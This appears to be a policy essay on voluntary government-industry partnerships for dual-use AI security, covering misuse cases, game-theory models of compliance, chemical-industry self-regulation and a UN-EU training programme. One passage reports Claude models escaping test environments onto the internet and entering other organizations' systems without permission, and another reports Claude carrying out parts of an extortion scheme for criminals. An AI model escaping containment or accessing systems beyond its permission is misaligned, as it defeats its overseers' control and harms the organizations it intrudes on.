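# How well voluntary government–industry partnerships work for dual-use AI security

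## What dual-use AI is, and how to judge a voluntary arrangement

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence built for peaceful or commercial purposes that can also serve military or harmful ones. For example, a model that explains chemistry to students can also help a poisoner, and a model that helps a bank find flaws in its software can help a thief find them too. Governments and AI companies have mostly tried to limit such uses through voluntary arrangements, which a company can decline or leave without breaking the law. These include running training courses, signing pledges, testing new models before release and warning each other of attacks.

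The term "dual-use" comes from arms control. According to *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined it in the 1990s to make the point that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had civilian purposes. Export-control officials still use it for technology with both civilian and military uses. People who study technology and society use it more loosely, for anything with a good or harmless main purpose and a harmful secondary one that its makers did not intend. The looser sense includes cybercrime and election interference, and it is the one that fits most of what governments now worry about. But the older sense persists in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), which likens US policy on the most capable models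 to the treatment of sensors, lasers and avionics under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among states.

### Three cases of misuse

Boulanin and colleagues give one case each from politics, cybercrime and war. Days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, just after the pre-election "silent period" had begun, an AI-generated audio clip appeared online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss how to commit electoral fraud. He quickly denied that it was genuine, but it went viral and he lost to a Russia-friendly rival. Researchers still disagree about whether the clip decided the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was directly involved in making it.

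In the cyber case, the AI company Anthropic reported in August 2025 that criminals had used its model Claude to steal personal data on a large scale and extort the owners. Besides giving advice, Claude chose which data to steal, set the ransom amounts and wrote the threatening notes, work that would otherwise have required skilled people.

Small commercial drones are an example of dual-use AI in the physical domain. Many models can now use AI to navigate on their own and follow people or objects, which is useful to farmers, photographers and soldiers. DJI, the largest maker, publicly opposes any weaponization of its products, but armies have used its drones on a massive scale, above all in Ukraine. A developer's stated intentions evidently do little to limit how others use its product.

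Boulanin and colleagues accept that criminals and armies repurpose all kinds of technology, such as the Toyota pick-up trucks that ISIS favoured. They see AI as different because it lowers the skill an attacker needs and lets the same attacker work at much larger scale. They also suggest that it may open up new ways of doing harm, but their evidence for this is thinner. They cite an experiment in which researchers showed that generative AI could design new toxic molecules, but an attack would require more than a design.

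Among the possible misuses of AI, specialists disagree most openly about weapons. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, warn that some models could help malicious actors get the knowledge to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI researchers tend to find this very alarming. Biosecurity experts more often reply that knowledge is only one requirement, and that biological weapons were neither easy nor cheap for past state programmes to make.

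### Misuse, accident and structure

Misuse is only one route from civilian AI to harm. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), where Boulanin and Palayer work, separate three:

- Misuse risk: someone deliberately uses a technology in a way that its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful.
- Accidental risk: the intended use has harmful effects that nobody intended. The system may fail, or it may work exactly as designed, as when social media algorithms that pick posts to suit each user also deepen political polarization.
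- Structural risk: the development and spread of AI shift economic, political or social conditions in a dangerous direction, with no single use or failure to blame.

Both publishing powerful AI models openly and withholding them can create structural risk. When developers publish their best models, military and malicious actors also gain from them. Withholding the models may lead states that lose out to respond with trade measures or destabilizing weapons programmes of their own. Boulanin and colleagues find both arguments plausible and see early signs of both outcomes.

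Their 2025 map of the risks classed the escape of a superintelligent system from human control as speculative. Something closer to that has since happened. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. These incidents are a long way from superintelligence, but they are real accidents with dual-use AI that involved no criminal.

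Boulanin and colleagues asked an invited group of experts from government, academia, civil society and industry to rate their worry about AI misuse from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 gave political misuse the top score, nine of 15 gave it to cyberattacks, and one of 14 gave it to physical attacks. Asked whether generative AI was "game-changing", nine of 14 said yes for the digital domain, eight of 15 for politics and three of 11 for the physical world. These numbers are best read as a rough ranking, because the group was small and answered before the advances of 2026. The researchers also noticed a familiarity bias. AI specialists stressed what was new, while specialists in a given threat compared AI with earlier technologies and were a little less concerned.

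The three authors argue that responsible innovation, which means looking early for harmful uses of one's research or product and reducing them, could prevent or soften most of these risks, whatever their type. That is believable for misuse and accidents, since a developer can change its own product. It looks too hopeful for structural risk, because no company can end a rivalry between great powers by changing its product, and one that holds back alone may lose ground to a competitor. The authors themselves call AI risk management a collective action problem and conclude that self-governance will not be enough.

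### The parties

Seven kinds of participant recur in the arrangements:

- AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the models and decide who gets access to them and when.
- CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of their models.
- UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, is the British government body that tests frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time.
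- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency, and its director decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409.
- The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) supports disarmament work across the United Nations and has run an education and dialogue project on civilian AI with SIPRI.
- The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous research institute within the UN that studies disarmament and security.
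- SIPRI is an independent institute, founded in 1966, that researches conflict, armaments and arms control.

CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. According to NIST, its parent agency, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and NIST now calls the centre the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. Its stated priorities are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

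### From advice to law

The arrangements between these parties vary greatly in strength. The weakest is advice, such as a course, guideline or toolkit, which a company can use or ignore. The workshops that SIPRI and UNODA held for students and companies are an example. In a signed pledge, a company makes a public promise, and critics can later compare its conduct with the text. The White House obtained such commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023. The White House accord of September 2026 is also a pledge. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

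A contract has more force than a pledge because, although nobody has to sign one, a party that breaks it may lose the business or end up in court. The government testing set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of Executive Order 14409, falls between the two because developers choose whether to take part, but those that do hand over their models under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. Binding rules, such as those in the EU's AI Act, have the most force because they impose legal duties and penalties for breaching them.

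Voluntary and compulsory arrangements are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration that issued the 2026 order also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows this may feel pressure to comply when the same officials make a voluntary request.

A company can also use its adherence to a voluntary code as evidence that it is obeying a law. The main example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is optional, but the duties behind the code are legally binding. Developers of the most advanced models must, for example, track and report serious incidents, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Signatories can show that they meet these duties by adhering to the code, and the European Commission offers them less administrative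 work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. However, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that adherence brings no legal presumption of conformity, so signatories still cannot be sure that regulators will find them compliant. When a company follows a code like this, it is hard to tell how much of its good behaviour is due to the code and how much to the law.

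### Four questions

Arrangements this different need a common yardstick. Four questions provide one:

1. Who takes part?
2. Do they do what they promised?
3. Did the arrangement change what they did?
4. Did risk fall?

Participation is usually easy to check. It matters because if five developers accept testing and a sixth with an equally capable model refuses, an attacker can use the sixth developer's model. Checking whether companies keep their promises is harder, and how hard depends on the wording. Anyone can see whether a company published a document by a certain date, but a promise to "prioritize" safety is so vague that it is nearly impossible to break.

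A company can keep a promise without changing its conduct. Suppose it already pays experts to try to get weapons advice out of its models, a form of testing known as red-teaming, and then signs a pledge to do so. It will keep the pledge without doing anything new. An arrangement should therefore be judged by what changed because of it, compared with what would have happened anyway. Even a real change in conduct may not reduce the danger if the new precaution is easy to get around.

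Evidence on additional effect and on risk is scarce, partly because there is no comparison group. To measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI system, researchers can give the system to one group and have another attempt the same task without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sets out draft practices for measuring uplift, on which CAISSI opened a public consultation in November 2026. But researchers can't randomly assign AI companies to a pledge. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, many of them join the same schemes, and those that stay out differ in other ways, such as the country they work in. Comparing a company before and after it signs is of limited help, because the models, the threats and the prospect of new laws change in the meantime.

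Catastrophes are also rare, so a few years without one are very weak evidence that an arrangement works. Suppose the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, and an arrangement cuts it to 1 per cent. The probability of three years without a catastrophe would then be about 97 per cent with the arrangement and 94 per cent without it. It would take roughly 227 years without a catastrophe before that record was ten times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. Smaller harms, such as ransomware attacks, happen often enough to count, but the count also depends on how skilled attackers are and how diligently people report attacks. Even when a case is well documented, as with the Slovak election, the size of the harm can remain in dispute.

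Secrecy also means that outsiders often cannot tell whether a test prevented harm or changed nothing. The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models is based on a classified benchmark. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier agreements that gave NIST access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Some of this secrecy is sensible. A detailed account of how a model helped testers towards a pathogen would be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone do harm.

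Partial answers are still possible. If government testers find a weakness and the company fixes it before release, this is good evidence of additional effect, provided someone outside can see the dates. If skilled red-teamers need days to get past safeguards that used to take them minutes, the risk from that model has probably fallen, although an attacker may switch to another one.

### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

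| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2022 | The Council of the European Union adopts the decision that funds the SIPRI–UNODA project on responsible innovation in AI. |
| 21 July 2023 | The White House announces voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110, the AI order of October 2023. |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI. |
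| 10 July 2025 | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears. |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409. |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and executives of six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. |
| 24 November 2026 | CAISSI asks for public comment on its draft practices for evaluating uplift. |

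## Why companies join voluntary schemes and when they keep their word

Careful testing before release costs an AI company money and delays its product. Much of the benefit goes to people who never bought the product, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals would otherwise have attacked with the model's help. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it unless somebody makes them pay for it. A company that holds back a model for testing may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

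### A game with two companies

Suppose two AI companies are about to release similar models, and each must decide whether to test carefully or skip testing. In the illustrative payoffs below, the first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

| | B tests carefully | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests carefully** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A skips testing** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

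If B tests, A gets 6 by testing and 8 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 2 by testing and 3 by skipping. A does better by skipping whether or not B tests, and the same is true of B. So both skip and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had tested. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each does better by not cooperating.

A penalty can reverse this. Suppose a company that skips testing is certain to lose a fixed amount. If that penalty is above 2, skipping pays less than testing whether the rival tests (less than 6) or skips (less than 1), so both companies test. If the penalty is between 1 and 2, each company wants to test only if the other skips, so one may test while the other doesn't.

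Trust alone doesn't help in this game, because A gains by skipping even if it is certain that B will test. Trust matters once skipping alone becomes unattractive, for example because customers prefer the company that tests. If the payoff for skipping alone falls from 8 to 5, A will test as long as it thinks B is more likely than not to test.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed a general version of this game. They found that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain more if all cooperate, and lose more if all defect. Cooperation is also more likely when a company loses little if its rival defects, and when the rival gains little by defecting. Companies in the same market also deal with each other repeatedly, so one that defects can expect retaliation later. For that reason, Askell and colleagues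 think a one-off game makes cooperation look harder than it is.

### Joining and complying

In the game, a company either tests or doesn't. A real company can also sign a promise to test and then break it, so why it joins a scheme and why it complies need separate explanations.

Companies join to protect their reputation, to get access to government expertise and to make regulation less likely. Reputation is a strong motive when the public can't tell one company from another. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations' environmental codes arise in industries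 that the public regards as unsafe or untrustworthy.

Companies can benefit from joining a voluntary scheme whether or not its members behave better. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that chemical accidents did less harm to other companies after the industry set up a body to regulate itself. This helped the companies, but it does not show that their plants had become safer.

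Government expertise is probably a bigger attraction in AI. A developer can hire its own chemists and hackers, but it can't run the NSA's classified cyber benchmark by itself. Joining may also bring regulatory relief, even if the law stays the same. Participants in voluntary pollution schemes tend to face fewer government inspections, according to earlier research that Zhang and Khanna (2020) review in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*.

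None of these benefits requires a company to keep its promise if nobody checks. Once inside, a company that cares only about profit will comply only if

c ≤ d × s

where c is the cost of complying, d is the chance that somebody sees a breach, and s is what the company loses if they do. Suppose, again for illustration, that complying costs 10 and exposure would cost 40. If the chance of exposure is 0.1, the expected loss from a breach is 4, and the company saves money by breaking its word. If the chance is 0.4, the expected loss is 16 and the company complies. The switch comes at 0.25. With the chance stuck at 0.1, exposure would have to cost 100 to have the same effect.

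A penalty above 2 was enough in the two-company game because the penalty was certain. If outsiders caught one in four companies that skipped what they had promised, the penalty would have to exceed 8.

Vague wording and a lack of monitoring both lower d. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the 2023 commitments. They scored signatories' public disclosures at 53 per cent on average.

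If a company promises only what it already does, c is close to zero and it will keep its word even if nobody checks.

The rule is too cynical about some companies when promises cost more to keep. To analyse a worst case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit. They don't find this assumption plausible, because the people who run and staff companies often care what their products do. They add that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can make them act that way.

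Zhang and Khanna found some evidence that exposure to criticism affects how companies behave after joining a voluntary scheme. They studied the 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1991 to cut emissions of 17 toxic chemicals. In their theory, joining earns a company some goodwill but also exposes it to accusations of greenwashing, or claiming environmental virtues it doesn't have. Heavier polluters are more likely to be accused, so they have reason to clean up, while lighter polluters can enjoy the goodwill and make less effort.

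Among plants that joined in the first year, those above an estimated emissions threshold emitted 55.3 per cent less than they would have outside the programme, while those below it emitted 113.4 per cent more. When Zhang and Khanna ignored the threshold, they found an average cut of 24.9 per cent, which hides the free-riders. But they found no free-riding when they added the plants that joined later, so the evidence for it is only suggestive.

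### The threat of law

The most influential economic argument for voluntary agreements is that they work when backed by a credible threat of legislation. Segerson and Miceli modelled such agreements in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and returned to the subject in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a regulator offers a polluter the chance to act voluntarily, and both know that legislation may follow if they fail to agree. An agreement lets the polluter choose the cheapest way to cut its emissions and reduces the regulator's administrative costs.

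Segerson and Miceli show that when a government negotiates with a single company, there is always some agreement that suits both sides. The company agrees to cut more pollution when legislation is more likely without a deal. Suppose a law would cost the company $20 million. If the law has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the company should be willing to spend up to $2 million on an agreement that prevents it. If the chance is 50 per cent, it should be willing to spend up to $10 million. A strong enough threat of legislation can even lead to the pollution cut that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

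A voluntary agreement is harder to reach with several companies than with one, because each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent legislation. Segerson and Miceli found that such free-riding can prevent an agreement. But in Dawson and Segerson's model, from *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2000), an industry must meet a collective target or face an emissions tax, and some companies still have reason to take part while others free-ride.

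Voluntary schemes can reduce pollution even when only some companies take part, because each company's cuts lower total emissions. Partial participation is much less useful against AI misuse, because attackers can switch to models from companies that haven't joined.

The threat of regulation also has to last after companies sign. If a modest voluntary scheme persuades legislators to drop a bill, the pressure that was meant to make companies keep their commitments disappears too. Some companies may join for this reason. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) cites a researcher who used formerly confidential industry documents to argue that the chemical industry's scheme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

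The Trump administration has sent AI developers mixed signals about this threat. It scrapped the 2023 order but made Anthropic suspend access to a model. A developer might reasonably conclude that new legislation is unlikely but that officials will intervene if a particular model alarms them. It would then have a reason to cooperate on its models' most dangerous capabilities but much less reason to keep its other promises.

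### Race pressure

Competition discourages compliance by raising c, the loss a company takes by complying. A month's delay for testing hurts a company much more if its nearest rival is two weeks behind than if the rival is two years behind.

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, describe how companies could end up in a race to the bottom on safety. Suppose the first company to develop a new kind of system gets the largest reward, the second gets less, and so on. If one company cuts its safety spending to move faster, it improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut their spending too. They all end up in roughly the places they would have had anyway, but with riskier products.

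Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is probably because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. In 2019 they thought all these pressures were weaker in AI. Buyers couldn't judge how safe a complex model was, and even its developers struggled to predict how it would fail. Many of the victims would be third parties, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the company could pay. This last point caps s, because a company can't lose more than it has.

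The argument holds only if being first is an advantage, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think they often do better. The paper analyzes pessimistic scenarios and does not measure what AI companies do.

OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The compliance rule gives reason to doubt promises like this, because keeping this one would be very expensive and people could keep arguing about whether a rival was close enough or safety-conscious enough to trigger it.

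### Responsible Care

The chemical industry is a good test of these ideas because researchers could measure what members of a voluntary scheme, Responsible Care, did and compare them with non-members. The scheme began in October 1989, and the industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, required every member to take part.

Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each chose how much and how, so in principle a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year. When King and Lenox studied the scheme, the association had never expelled a member for non-compliance, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust rules limit how far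 competitors may punish each other. Both d and s in the compliance rule were therefore low.

King and Lenox compared about 1,500 companies with 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. US factories must report their toxic emissions to a public EPA register, the Toxic Release Inventory, so they could track the same 246 chemicals throughout. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

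In 1990, 130 companies in the sample belonged to the scheme. They were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other companies, which fits the reputation motive. They also polluted more than similar companies outside the scheme. Over the next six years, they improved more slowly than non-members in the simpler of two analyses, but the gap was no longer statistically significant in the other, which controlled for fixed differences between companies. That second analysis was a weak test because it relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox concluded that the scheme probably hadn't sped up its members' progress, but were more cautious about saying that it had slowed it.

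The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. If there had been no non-members for comparison, the association could have presented this as proof of success. King and Lenox do mention, in the scheme's favor, that it may have drawn public attention to non-members and pushed them to improve.

A serious problem with such comparisons is that members choose to join. If companies joined because they found their pollution unusually hard to reduce, their slow progress would be little evidence of the scheme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address this by looking for influences that made a company more likely to join but didn't directly affect the plant they were studying. In an example from their working paper, pressure from local regulators in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical as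 a whole more likely to join, but it wouldn't directly make Dow clean up a plant in Louisiana.

They used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the scheme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would offset more than three years of decline. The method relies on the debatable assumption that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants, but it deals with self-selection better than King and Lenox could.

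The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates favour the scheme, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

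The compliance rule suggests why companies would keep their word on accidents but not on pollution, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. A serious accident damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so preventing one partly pays for itself. Serious accidents are also hard to hide. Employers had to report any that killed someone or put three people in hospital, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. Emissions were also on a public register, but it took researchers years to establish which plants were dirty for their size.

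### What outside certification changed

Critics of the early scheme had an obvious remedy in outside audits. The association announced them in 2002, launched them in 2005 and required every member to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Members then had to renew their certificates every three years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. These findings can't rule out a small benefit, but they don't support the idea that audits fixed the scheme.

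What the auditors checked probably explains much of this. According to an early draft of Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's study (2013), a company had to show that it had a management system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress towards them, but it didn't have to reach any particular level of emissions. Audits therefore made it easier to catch a company without the right procedures, but a company with good procedures and heavily polluting plants could still pass. An AI audit could fail in the same way if the auditor confirmed that a developer had a safety framework but never tested whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

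By 2002, government rules also covered 75 per cent of the activities in the original scheme, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Certification could therefore add less, because members and non-members alike now had to do most of what the scheme required.

King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders". Their example was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's safety body, which has a stronger reputation than Responsible Care. It inspects plants and has twice passed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Nuclear operators also faced less economic competition than chemical companies, so they had less to lose by being careful. This is only one case, and the favourable assessment comes from a single book, but it fits both the compliance rule and the argument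 about the threat of law. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King likewise argues that effective schemes combine outside coercion with impartial checks.

### What does not carry over to AI

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the chemical industry. This makes cooperation easier in some ways, since a handful of developers can watch each other closely, and one or two may value the industry's reputation enough to contribute more than their share. But there are too few of them for the statistical methods above. There are many more AI companies below the frontier, but the small and medium-sized ones that Boulanin and colleagues consulted said that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority.

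AI also changes much faster. Researchers needed about a decade of data to judge Responsible Care, and its certificates lasted three years. A three-year-old test result is almost useless for judging the model a company sells today. Speed can also weaken the incentive to cooperate. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress makes development more like a single round of a game than a long series of rounds, and a company that expects to win outright has little reason to fear retaliation later.

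The biggest difference between the chemical industry and AI is that AI has no public register of misuse comparable to the Toxic Release Inventory. Chemical companies had to report emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, so outsiders could discover that members were doing no better than non-members. King and Lenox thought that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. In AI, most of the evidence, such as logs of dangerous requests and records of failed safeguards, is on the developers' own servers.

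## Awareness and training programmes on peace and security risks

The compliance rule depends on companies knowing how their products could do harm, but many AI researchers and small companies have never considered this. Training programmes show them how criminals or armies might use their work and what they can do about it. A programme can reduce risk only if participants behave differently afterwards.

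UNODA and SIPRI began running such a programme with EU money in early 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) gave it €1,782,285.71 for 36 months, or just under €600,000 a year. It aimed to involve civilian AI researchers and companies more in preventing the misuse of their work. The governments that adopted the decision ruled out using the project to create new standards, principles or regulation because they wanted to decide those themselves.

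*Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022), the European External Action Service's plan behind the decision, explains why the EU started with researchers. Algorithms and data are intangible and change fast, so their spread is hard to control. Private companies do much of the research and want to protect their secrets. People and equipment capable of repurposing AI are available worldwide. If misuse is that hard to stop after release, it makes sense to approach the people who decide what to build and publish. The plan describes students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as especially important because they are still in the classroom.

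### What the programme promised and delivered

The organizers did nearly everything they had planned. The table compares the 2022 plan with the activities that Boulanin and colleagues list or cite in their November 2025 report.

| Activity | Planned in 2022 | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues between experts from different fields | Up to 9, including 2 open to the public | 7 thematic dialogues and 2 public panels |
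| Private-sector roundtables | Up to 6 | 6 |
| Workshops for students | 5 | 5 |
| Roundtables with professors and faculty | No separate target | 4 |
| Handbook | 1 | 1, in July 2025 |
| Final public report | 1 | 1, in November 2025 |
| Podcast episodes | About 10 | At least 4 by April 2024 |
| Blog posts | 9 or 10 | At least 6 by February 2025 |

Besides these activities, the plan promised results. After the workshops, students and teachers were supposed to be able to use methods of responsible innovation and pass them on to others. A network of teachers and students would spread the material, and companies would build the methods into their existing risk management. The planners said that the workshops' value would be "demonstrated through pre and post activity surveys". The final text, published in Polish as the Council of the European Union's *Decyzja Rady (WPZiB) 2022/2269* (2022), still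 includes this promise.

Boulanin and colleagues, two of whom work at SIPRI and one at UNODA, describe what they heard at the events but give no survey results. Their accounts help identify people's concerns but can't show how much people learned from a workshop. The Council's evaluation relies on quarterly reports that UNODA and SIPRI write together. Grant recipients normally report on their grants, but here the people running the programme also supplied most of the evidence for judging it.

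The programme had more trouble reaching people outside Europe. It planned four workshops, each pairing a university in the EU with one from a different region (Latin America and the Caribbean, North America, Africa, and Asia and the Pacific). The organizers held these in Malmö, Tallinn, Lisbon and Brussels, and a later one in New York. Students did come from far away, but many needed visas. In October 2025 UNODA asked for more time, partly because participants from the Global South were finding visas harder to get. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) extended the project to 31 March 2026 at no extra cost, so that UNODA could hold an event in the Global South.

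### Inside a workshop

The student workshops lasted two days. According to UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025), 24 students attended in Malmö in November 2023, 18 in Tallinn in February 2024 and 18 in Lisbon in June 2024. If the other two workshops were about the same size, the programme trained roughly 100 students in person. The Tallinn students came from 13 countries, including China, India, Iran and Singapore, and the Lisbon group included Syrian and South Korean students. Few other arrangements for dual-use AI security bring Chinese, Iranian and European engineers together.

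Students needed no background in AI ethics or international security, and they had no homework. In Tallinn they attended interactive seminars, answered live polls and worked through scenarios in red and blue teams. In such exercises, the red team looks for ways to misuse a technology and the blue team for ways to prevent that misuse. The students also wrote their own risk assessments and challenged each other's ideas. Those who completed a workshop received a United Nations certificate.

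Boulanin and colleagues break responsible innovation into three steps: identify the risks and benefits of the work, estimate how likely and large they are, and use the results to decide what to build or release. They give a new algorithm for controlling drone swarms as an example of research with obvious potential for misuse. Suppose a doctoral student has written such an algorithm and wants to post the code on GitHub, a public website for sharing software.

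The student would first ask who else might want the swarm algorithm. A farmer could use a swarm to survey crops, and an army or armed group could use one to overwhelm air defences. The student would then ask how much difference publication would make. Withholding the code would achieve little if similar code is already online, but publishing it could matter a great deal if the algorithm solves a problem that has held armed groups back.

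The student then has more choices than publishing everything or nothing. Boulanin and colleagues suggest asking peer reviewers about possible harm, consulting the university's ethics board, leaving out sensitive details, releasing a version with reduced capabilities, and checking that research partners can be trusted. The researchers who showed that generative AI could design toxic molecules published the general logic of their experiment but left out some sensitive details needed to repeat it.

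This kind of exercise is harder for people who do theoretical work. Many doctoral students at the workshops said it took considerable imagination to see how their research could eventually cause harm. Practice with scenarios probably helps, because a red team has to come up with a specific attacker and plan. But a student who does well in a scenario that the organizers chose for its obvious dangers can still miss a less obvious danger in their own research.

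UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025) is meant to take the method beyond workshop participants, to teachers who can use it in their courses and researchers who can read it on their own. The 2022 plan called for an introduction to international law and export controls, and practical tools such as risk assessment templates. One chapter, UNODA's *Responsible innovation for peace and security* (2025), is a how-to guide of about 20 pages. Boulanin and colleagues say the handbook also contains activities for professors to run with their students.

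The programme's reach depends more on the handbook than on the workshops. A hundred students are a tiny share of the people who will work in AI, so teachers need to repeat the exercises every year. The best sign of success would be that universities add the exercises to compulsory courses and keep them there after EU funding ends.

### Large companies, small companies and students

Boulanin and colleagues found a wide gap between the biggest AI companies and everyone else. The largest companies now publish safety frameworks that treat misuse as a priority, and they can afford to hire specialists in biology, chemistry and security. Representatives of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic and Boston Dynamics told the researchers that they had detected or quickly stopped many kinds of misuse. Boston Dynamics developed its own ways to detect when someone has armed one of its robot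 dogs, fires a weapon from it or takes it somewhere with gunfire. The companies also admitted that they couldn't foresee every way people might misuse a product or get around its safeguards.

Small and medium-sized companies make up the largest share of the AI industry in Europe and typically have few or no resources for work on peace and security risks. The companies that Boulanin and colleagues consulted often lacked the vocabulary to connect their products with international security. Students had the same difficulty. The researchers call both groups' understanding "superficial and uneven" but describe their evidence for this as anecdotal.

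Even so, the finding is plausible, and the true gap in understanding may be wider. Small companies that attend a roundtable on misuse are probably more interested in the subject than those that decline to, and SIPRI and UNODA selected students partly for their motivation. If these participants had only a superficial understanding, the average student or small company is unlikely to have a deeper one.

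At an online roundtable, the small companies asked for checklists, self-assessments and basic ways to screen customers that wouldn't require a compliance department. A company that sells navigation software for drones might need only a page of questions:

- What is the worst thing a hostile customer could do with this software?
- Who is the buyer, and does the stated use make sense for that buyer?
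- Can the software keep drones away from airports and other sensitive places?
- Can the company cancel a licence or withhold updates if a customer misuses the product?
- Who decides what to do when an order looks suspicious?

In the compliance rule, a checklist lowers c, the cost of complying. Writing a screening procedure from scratch could take a small company weeks, while adapting someone else's might take a day. This makes the request more promising than a general appeal to take misuse seriously. But the checklist would not change d, the chance that somebody notices a breach, so a company that didn't want to lose an order could still tick the boxes without looking closely at the customer.

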